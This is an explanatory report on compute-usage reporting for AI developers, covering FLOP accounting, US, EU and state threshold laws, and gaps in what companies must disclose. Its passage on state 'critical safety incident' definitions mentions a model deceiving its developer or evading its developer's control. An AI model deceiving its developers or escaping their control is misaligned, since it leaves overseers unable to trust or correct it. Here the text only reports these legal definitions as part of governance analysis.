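# Compute Usage Reporting for AI Training and Deployment

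## What a compute-usage report measures

A compute-usage report records how much computing power an AI developer used over some period and what the developer used it for, such as training models, running experiments, serving customers, or doing safety work. Compute means the computing work that goes into building or running an AI system. Engineers count it in arithmetic operations or chip time, and many of the difficulties with these reports come from converting between the two.

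AI developers would file most such reports, because they hold the records. Cloud companies that rent out chips could also file them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list mandatory reporting by both groups among the ways a government could learn about AI development. Proposals differ on who should read the reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a US advocacy group, wants confidential quarterly filings to the federal government on how far AI has automated AI research, plus an extra filing within four business days of a material change. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that outside auditors check each company's figures and that the company ideally publish them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside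 frontier labs* already provides a public snapshot of that company's metrics, including compute allocation. No law in force requires monthly compute reports. Monthly reporting is under discussion, and would be more frequent than the quarterly filings above but less frequent than the fortnightly disclosure that Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

Developers probably have most of the raw data already. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says frontier companies are likely to track compute meticulously, for cost control and infrastructure planning, and that the main difficulty is sorting the uses into categories. The industry lacks a common way of recording the numbers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that shared accounting rules let a lender compare one firm's accounts with another's, whereas compute records can be inconsistent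 even between two divisions of a single company.

### The units

The smallest unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Training a large model takes so many of these that totals are written as powers of ten, such as 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. Multiplying it by time gives an amount of work in FLOP. The notation causes confusion because the abbreviations for work and speed can differ only in whether the final "s" is capitalized. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, uses "FLOPs" for work and "FLOPS" for speed.

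A GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) in use or reserved for one hour. It is the natural unit for a usage log, but it doesn't account for the kind of chip. Twenty GPU-days now represent far more arithmetic than they did a decade ago, a problem that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* aims to correct. Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on the inputs to AI, and much of the public knowledge about compute comes from its estimates.

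To add up different kinds of chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same capacity. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100s. Using 8-bit numbers is a convention, and *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) used 16-bit speed instead. Shorter number formats are less precise but faster to process, and some chips gain more speed from them than others. The same fleet can therefore have a different total in H100-equivalents depending on the format, so Dean and Larsen sensibly want companies to publish their conversion ratios.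 H100-equivalents also measure only arithmetic speed. How well a chip serves customers also depends on its memory and its links to other chips, so Epoch AI released a separate index for inference capacity in November 2026.

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs, whether for customers or inside the company. Training comes first and is more concentrated, but both use GPU-hours, often on the same chips.

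The last term is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. A chip can be busy for a full hour and still reach only 40% of its peak because it spends much of that time waiting for data from memory or other chips. This differs from idle time, when a chip has no workload.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method starts from the model. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips perform roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a pass through the model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Inference stops there. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chips work out how to adjust the parameters. For each layer they calculate how the error changes with the layer's parameters and how it changes with the layer's input, and each of those calculations costs about as much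 as the forward pass did. Two plus four makes six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 10 billion parameters and one trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If the developer runs through the data twice, the estimate doubles. For a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only some of its parts, Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only the active parts.

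The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer, and it is easy to pick the wrong figure. For the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, but an asterisk marks this as the speed "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Speeds without sparsity are half as high, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page for its cluster users. Ordinary training is dense, meaning that it doesn't use sparsity, so the right figure is about 989 trillion. The two are easy to confuse because 1,979 trillion is also the H100's correct dense speed for 8-bit numbers. Using it for a 16-bit training run doubles the compute total.

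An H100 running at its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s performs 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18. Multiplying the H100-hours in a log by this second figure gives an estimate of the operations performed. If the 10-billion-parameter model occupied 500 H100s for 100 hours, the log would show 50,000 GPU-hours, and the hardware estimate would be about 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

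Outsiders can use the same method even when a developer discloses very little. For Image GPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI mentioned only "roughly 2500 V100-days" (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip). Epoch AI made informed guesses of 16-bit arithmetic at 125 trillion FLOP/s and 30% utilisation, which gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

### Why the two estimates disagree

The worked example gave 6 × 10^22 FLOP by one method and 7.1 × 10^22 by the other. The figures match if the chips ran at 34% of peak instead of 40%, so the difference does not necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large distributed runs at 30% to 50%, and its older collection of examples ranges from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. A GPU-hour log without a measured utilisation rate therefore leaves the number of operations uncertain by a factor of about two.

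The chips may also have done arithmetic that the formula leaves out. Engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and having the chips calculate them again (recomputation). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. The hardware method captures the extra 0.5 × 10^25 only if the engineers measured utilisation by counting every operation the chips executed, rather than just those the model needed. A figure such as "40% utilisation" is therefore ambiguous unless the company explains which operations it counted.

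The factor of 6 is an approximation. Epoch AI calculated the compute for the original Transformer, the 2017 design from which today's language models descend, layer by layer and got about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. Applying the factor to all 213 million parameters gives 9.6 × 10^18, over a third more, because about 62 million of those parameters are in lookup tables that involve no arithmetic. The error is smaller in large models, where such tables hold a small share of the parameters.

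For a handful of models with enough public detail, Epoch AI estimated compute both by counting operations and from hardware and training time, and the two estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. It prefers to count operations where it can, since outsiders usually have to guess at utilisation. The error is much larger when outsiders have to guess at nearly everything. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is based on secondhand reports about hardware and training time, and its confidence class allows for an error of up to a factor of 31 in either direction. A developer can make a far more accurate estimate from its own logs, which is a good part of the argument for having developers report.

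### Capacity, period use and the total for one model

Capacity is the stock of chips on a given date, measured in H100-equivalents or sometimes in electrical power. It indicates how much computing a company could do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate starts from OpenAI's disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts, and a second calculation from reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million.

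The chips a company can use may differ from the chips it owns. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, while Google owns many chips that its laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use because Google rents them to other firms or needs them elsewhere. A report of capacity owned would therefore greatly understate the compute available to OpenAI. Epoch AI calls its own estimates "compute use", but they also measure only the size of each fleet on a given date and don't record the work it did.

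Period use is the number of GPU-hours a company used between two dates, broken down by purpose. A regulator needs this figure to know whether a company has shifted chips from serving customers to research. A fleet of 100,000 H100s has the capacity to supply at most 72 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month, and a complete report accounts for all of them, including those that went unused. Dean and Larsen count spare machines, downtime and newly installed racks as idle compute, which makes up 7% of the total in their illustrative disclosure.

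The third quantity is a model's cumulative training compute, the number of operations counted under a given rule over its whole training. Legal thresholds such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP apply to this number. If the company with 100,000 H100s uses 20,000 of them for one training run at 40% utilisation, the run adds about 2 × 10^25 FLOP a month and reaches about 4 × 10^25 after two. A monthly report that gave only percentages would show the run using 20% of capacity in both months, but not that the model's total had doubled.

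No one can infer how a company used its chips from the compute totals for its finished models. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, so a regulator who saw only the totals for released models would have missed most of that compute.

### Why governments took an interest

Governments can observe compute more easily than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to trace. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that use a lot of power, and Sastry and colleagues add that only a few firms can make such chips. A developer also knows how much compute a large training run will use long before anyone can test the finished model, because it plans the run and reserves the hardware months ahead. Within limits, more compute also produces more capable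 models.

Compute measurements have serious limits. Better algorithms get more from the same chips, and Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that small, specialised systems could be dangerous while using too little compute for any compute rule to catch. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), the Washington technology think tank ITIF called compute thresholds a poor standard for judging risk and wanted performance to trigger reporting instead. This is a strong objection to using compute alone to decide which models face legal duties. It matters less for a usage report, which is meant to show what a company does with its chips. ITIF accepted in the same comments that data on the industry would help the federal government understand it.

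## First calls for reporting and the United States reporting order, 2022 to January 2025

Early calls for developers to report their compute came from researchers, who wanted reporting to become a voluntary norm. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute*, which accompanied an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, asked machine learning researchers and engineers to state consistently how much compute they had used. Epoch AI argued that the figures would help show how much of AI's improvement came from scale and how much from new algorithms, help forecasters anticipate new capabilities, and give regulators, and companies writing their own internal rules, a concrete measure to use.

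One number per model, published whenever the paper comes out, is enough for the first two reasons. A regulator needs figures from the companies least inclined to publish them, preferably before training ends, and a norm among authors can't provide those.

Sastry and colleagues made a fuller policy case in February 2024, by which time the United States had already ordered some reporting. They also discuss an international registry of AI chips and privacy-preserving monitoring of what runs on them, though reporting probably needs the least new infrastructure of the three. They disagree among themselves about which measures are desirable, and they warn that compute rules could leak commercial secrets, threaten privacy and concentrate power. They therefore advise governments not to regulate small-scale computing. Their claim that compute is easy to measure, report and verify is too strong. Compute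 is easier to measure, report and verify than data or algorithms, but a log of GPU-hours can leave the number of operations uncertain by a factor of two.

Developers also have reasons to distort their own reports. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites growing incentives for AI companies to obscure results, and proposes that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries, much as they already use banks to detect money laundering. A cloud company would protect models from theft, keep records of large-scale use, verify who its customers are and what they are doing, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. It could report to the government from its records.

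Cloud companies already hold billing and basic technical data about how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish a large training run from inference and to estimate the compute it used, without looking at the customer's code or data. These records don't show what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A customer might also disguise a training run, and they list robustness to such evasion among the unsolved problems. Some leading developers run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing that a company provides to itself, but the company would then be reporting on itself.

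### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and from owners of large computing clusters.

The developers it covered were those building, or showing an intent to build, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. It is hard to apply that definition to a model that doesn't exist yet. The order therefore set numerical thresholds, which would apply until Commerce wrote its own:

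- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations;
- any cluster in a single data centre with networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. The 10-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example used 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would have come close to the biological threshold if its training data had been protein sequences.

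The cluster threshold corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at their dense 16-bit speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. The order didn't specify a number format, and at the chip's 8-bit speed half as many would reach the threshold. A cluster with a peak of exactly 10^20 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation, performs 10^26 operations in 29 days, so the threshold covered owners who could train a reportable model in about a month. A developer with a quarter of that capacity could train one in about four months.

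Developers above the threshold had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training activities, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous capabilities and flaws, and what the company had done in response.

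Cluster owners had to report that the cluster existed, where it was, and how much total computing power it had.

The order used compute to determine which developers had to report, but it did not list a model's training compute among the things they had to disclose. The only compute figure it required was the capacity of a cluster. It did not require companies to report how much compute they used over a given period, so a company could have complied without saying how it divided its chips between research and customers. Developers had to provide information "on an ongoing basis", but the order set no interval.

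The legal power came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry able to supply the country's defence. It lets the President require reports, inspect company records and take sworn testimony to administer the act, and it explicitly covers studies of what the industrial base can do. Commerce argued that military suppliers already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive, so the government had to know who was building those models, how reliable they were, and whether an adversary could steal or misuse them.

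Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, called this an abuse of a Korean War-era law. The objection looks weak against a single industry survey, which the act describes, but has more force against a permanent duty to hand over safety test results, where the link to military supply is less direct.

### The survey of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency responsible for export controls and defence-industry surveys, sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, just inside the 90-day deadline. It went to companies the bureau had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke about the plan at a Stanford event, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The responses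 were supposed to cover some of AI companies' most sensitive projects.

The White House emphasised safety testing more than compute. Its AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, told the Associated Press that the government wanted to know AI systems were safe before companies released them. But Boak (2024) pointed out in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies didn't yet have to follow a common standard for the tests. Their answers may therefore have been hard to compare.

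Commerce had collected initial survey responses from major AI developers and compute providers by September 2024, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, describes the survey as a one-off sent to selected companies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls it a pilot.

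This is good evidence that a government can quickly get answers from AI companies under an existing law, but much weaker evidence that the answers were useful. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such responses unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence. Someone has filed a public-records request, shown on MuckRock's *AI disclosures* page, for what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others sent to Commerce under section 4.2. Confidentiality may well have made companies more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the quality of the only filings known to have come out of the order.

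### The quarterly proposal

The bureau proposed regular reporting in September 2024. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It would also have covered universities and research centres. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

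A filer had to notify the bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or if it planned to do either within six months. The bureau left biological models above 10^23 operations to a separate survey.

In its cluster definition, the bureau raised the executive order's networking figure from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines sit in one data centre. It also specified speed "without sparsity" and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and each clarification removes a possible factor-of-two error. The text still didn't name a number format, so a cluster could meet the threshold at its 8-bit speed but not at its 16-bit speed.

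The proposal also applied the 10^26 threshold to each training run, whereas the order had applied it to each model. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and 5 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from feedback on its outputs. The model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither stage exceeds the threshold alone. The proposal defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data", including fine-tuning, but didn't say whether to add the stages together.

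Notifications would have been due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each would have covered plans for the following six months, so an April notification would have covered plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

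The six-month forecast mattered because a run could start and finish between two filings. If a company decided on 20 April to train a model throughout May, the run would first appear in its July notification. The company then had 30 days to answer questions, so the details might not reach the bureau until mid-August, some ten weeks after training had ended. If the company had made the same plan a week earlier, the bureau would have heard about it before the run began. A forecast can therefore make up for a long reporting interval, but only when plans are firm enough to declare and don't change much. Monthly filing would have shortened the delay for the run planned on 20 April but not removed it.

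The questions had to cover the same subjects as the executive order: training activities and their security, control of the weights, and red-team results. They could also cover other matters of safety, reliability or national security. The bureau's questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, which the Institute for Law & AI read as an extremely broad power to gather information. That flexibility would have helped the bureau keep up with changes in the technology, but regular reports are most useful when they cover the same questions each time. Although the proposal set reporting dates, it did not specify fixed measurements or require a standard table of training compute, let alone a breakdown of the compute used in each reporting period.

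A company that had reported a covered activity had to keep filing after the activity ended, confirming for each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report. A company whose only notification came in April 2025 would have sent these short emails until January 2027. The requirement was sensible because without it the bureau couldn't tell an inactive company from one that had failed to report.

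The bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or a sixth of one employee's working year. This seems small for a company that can afford 100,000 H100s, although open-ended questions could have raised the figure. Americans for Prosperity Foundation nevertheless said the requirements were burdensome and threatened proprietary information. *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), a comment for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, called for broader quarterly reports on red-teaming and safety practices, a confidential channel for employees, and a registry of large collections of chips.

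The proposal let the bureau send back an incomplete answer but set out no routine for checking whether a complete answer was true. An employee reporting channel or a chip registry would have given the bureau something to compare with a company's account. The Defense Production Act would have allowed inspections, so the gap was in the proposal's design rather than the bureau's legal power.

### The cloud proposal

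Commerce had already proposed a rule for cloud companies in January 2024, under a different part of the executive order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) relied on a different legal power, emergency economic powers, and addressed the concern that foreign hackers could rent American servers, including to train models that would help with cyberattacks. The rule would require providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing on which customers run their own software, to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain training runs.

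A provider had to file within 15 days of a covered transaction, or of learning that one had occurred. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services had to report to their American supplier by the same deadline, and the supplier had to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. An American company that invested in a foreign developer by giving it computing credits rather than cash would also have to report if it had reason to believe the developer would use them for a covered model. A training run that wasn't covered at the start could become covered if changes during training gave the provider reason to think the model would meet the technical conditions.

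Each report had to identify the customer, its owners and its means of payment. It also had to give:

- the estimated number of operations in the training run;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- information on training practices, including the main type of AI chip;
- how the customer protected model weights, and any serious security breaches in the previous four years.

Unlike the quarterly proposal, this rule required every report to include a compute estimate. But Commerce would have had trouble checking the estimate, because the hardware method needs the chip type, the dates, the number of chips and their utilisation, and the rule didn't expressly require the last two.

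The rule also did not say how large a run had to be. Commerce left the technical conditions to later interpretive rules. Until it settled them, the executive order's default covered models that required more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a cluster that met the 10^20 definition. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal gave no workable standard for deciding which transactions to report and ignored how little some providers can find out about their customers.

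The objection was a good one, since providers had to report any transaction that "could result in" a covered model. A customer who rents 20,000 H100s for six months could pass 10^26 operations by training one model on all of them at 40% utilisation, or could train a hundred small models instead. The provider might not be able to tell which from the rental contract. The techniques that Heim and colleagues describe might distinguish the two cases once the chips are running, but a 15-day deadline that starts with the transaction could expire before then. The penalties would also have given providers good reason to report too much. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists a civil fine of up to $250,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and up to 20 years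 in prison for wilful violations.

The rule covered only foreign customers, so an American company could have rented the same chips for the same training run without triggering a report. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to also record and verify domestic customers whose use reached frontier scale. That would have given the government a second source of information on American developers that rent computing power.

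### Revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Commerce had not finalized the quarterly rule or the cloud rule by then. AGORA lists the quarterly rule as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, and it still listed the cloud rule as a proposal in March 2025.

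The quarterly reporting cycle never ran. Comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024, so the earliest realistic filing date was 15 January 2025, five days before the order was revoked. Nobody found out whether companies could forecast their training runs six months ahead, whether the bureau could turn their answers into a consistent series, or whether a court would accept the Defense Production Act as the basis for an ongoing reporting requirement. The 10^26 threshold was also little tested. The bureau noted in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the first filings would mostly have concerned clusters and future plans.

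The revocation ended the presidential mandate for both kinds of AI report, but not the Defense Production Act, the statute behind the survey. A President can still use that act to demand information from AI companies without a new law from Congress. The part of the cloud rule about training runs depended on the order Trump revoked, but the part about customer identification had a separate basis in an executive order from January 2021.

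## What threshold laws make companies report, 2024 to 2026

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the European Union already had a compute threshold. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extra duties on companies whose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use the executive order's threshold of 10^26. All four laws use a compute total to determine which companies must give the government information, but most of that information is about risk. Only the European law expressly requires a company to document how much compute it used to train a model.

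### What a threshold is for

A regulator can't examine every AI model closely, so it needs an easy way to set aside the great majority that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that a compute threshold should serve as this initial filter and do little else. Developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance, and it rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts most startups and universities. Developers gain little by cutting compute to stay under the threshold, because the same methods with less compute produce a weaker model.

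The link between compute and danger is much looser, because it depends on three imperfect correlations. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. But larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks. The risk from a capable model also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

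Heim and Koessler think crossing a threshold should mainly trigger notification, testing and risk assessment. The choice of safeguards should then depend on the results, and a developer that has already taken precautions could drop them if they prove unnecessary. The EU's Digital Services Act already works this way for online platforms. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it poses to society, although the number of users doesn't show that it poses any.

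Capability tests are a better guide to risk than compute, and Heim and Koessler want them used at a later stage. The tests make a poor initial filter because they require a trained model. ITIF's suggestion that performance should trigger reporting has the same weakness, since the government would learn about a training run only after it had produced a model to test.

A threshold law applies to a model based only on whether its training compute exceeds the threshold. A company that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP has the same duties as one that uses ten times as much, and a regulator can apply the law to both without seeing either total. Each company has to know its own total, but the law need not require the company to report it. Executive Order 14110 worked this way, and so do the state laws.

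Legislators have not adopted Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only the compute used in pre-training, the large initial run. They argued that the research linking compute to performance had measured pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model). Other developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a total that included their work would need constant revision.

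The EU act's preamble counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data toward a model's training compute. The three state laws count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification the developer makes. Counting these later stages looks like the better choice now that developers spend much more compute on reinforcement learning for reasoning models. The state laws also cover a model if its training stages together exceed 10^26 operations, even if none does alone. The Commerce Department's proposed quarterly reporting rule left that question open.

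### The European Union's AI Act

The act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A company would have trouble applying that definition to its own work, so Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also put a model in this class on other grounds, such as its training data or its number of users. Heim and Koessler considered the compute threshold the most concrete of these criteria and probably the most important in the near term.

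Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. The second trigger matters because developers plan large runs in advance. A company that trains one model on 20,000 H100s, as in the earlier example, crosses the threshold after about 15 days. It knows from its own plan that the run will cross the threshold, so its two weeks should begin before training does. If they began only when the run crossed the threshold, the notice could arrive on day 29.

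Article 52 requires only one notification per model, even if the run continues for another four months and reaches 10^26 FLOP. The Commission learns early that a large model is coming, which is more than any state law provides, but it doesn't get a series of figures showing how fast the total is growing.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. Heim and Koessler approve of this exception because compute is a crude guide to risk. A successful rebuttal relieves the provider of later duties, but the provider must still notify the Commission.

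Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on from attack. It does not require providers to report compute.

Providers record the compute figure in the model's technical documentation. Under Annex XI of the EU AI Act, this documentation must include the computational resources used to train the model (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request.

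This documentation is the closest any of the four laws comes to a compute report, but it is still quite far from one. It gives the total compute for one model and doesn't break down the company's compute by month or purpose. It covers only models the company puts on the European market. Experiments, abandoned models and the compute used to serve customers don't need their own files.

The duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under the act's original timetable, the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026, so for the first year it had to rely mostly on their cooperation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which should be enough to make a large company take documentation requests seriously.

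### California, New York and Illinois

California acted first among the states, enacting SB 53 on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December after agreeing with legislators to amend it in the new year, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law modelled largely on the other two, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

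All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, before the total passes 10^26. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

New York originally had a spending condition instead. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes it as compute costs above $100 million, on top of the 10^26 threshold. At $1.80 per H100-hour, Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million. The same hourly price with 40% utilisation gives about $126 million. Whether the law covered a model near the threshold could therefore have depended on how efficiently the developer's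 chips ran, with less efficient developers more likely to be covered.

The amendment replaced this condition with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue is easier to check, but it doesn't measure how much computing a company uses. A well-funded company could spend billions of dollars on training and still avoid the heavier duties until its revenue reached the threshold.

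Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report gives the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The report does not have to include the model's training compute.

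The regular reports cover internal use, meaning a company's use of its own models, including unreleased ones. Every three months, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use. The laws define catastrophic risk as the risk of a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control.

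A compute figure would be most useful in this part of the state laws. Suppose a company increases the share of its chips used for AI agents that do its research from 5% to 30%. Even if each agent behaves as before, there are more of them and more work for people to supervise. The company could rate the risk as low in its quarterly summaries before and after the increase, without mentioning the change in scale. The laws don't require it to report the compute figure, though it might well do so voluntarily.

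Three months is also only the default. In California a developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change. One company in California could therefore report quarterly and another twice a year, and officials comparing them would have to work with different periods. The laws also require summaries of "any assessment", so a company that made no assessment in a given quarter may have nothing to send.

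Developers must report critical safety incidents much sooner, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. All three states require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include a model causing injury after its developer loses control of it, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The definitions don't cover a sudden expansion of training or a large shift of chips into research.

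New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact people. The company must renew it every two years, or earlier if its information changes materially or the model's ownership changes. Illinois requires renewal every year. A company that fails to file in New York faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The New York attorney general can seek larger penalties for other violations, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one.

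None of these reporting duties requires a company to state how much compute it used, so each company decides for itself whether a model has passed 10^26 operations. A company that calculates 9 × 10^25 doesn't have to show its calculation. Chip logs can leave the total uncertain by a factor of two, so an honest company could wrongly conclude that its model is below the threshold. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements, so outsiders may notice if a company is missing from it.

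Officials in New York could ask companies for more without a new statute. The act authorises the new office that will run it to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and the disclosure statement must contain whatever information the office requires. Those powers might cover a compute total or even a quarterly breakdown, though a company could argue that the legislature intended them to be narrower.

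Illinois has gone further on verification. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can have no financial interest in the company and must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The company must then publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The audit covers compliance with the law's safety and transparency duties, so an auditor might look at training compute totals to see whether the company had left out a model. But the company doesn't report its compute use, so the auditor has no reported figure to confirm.

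### Whether the thresholds should move

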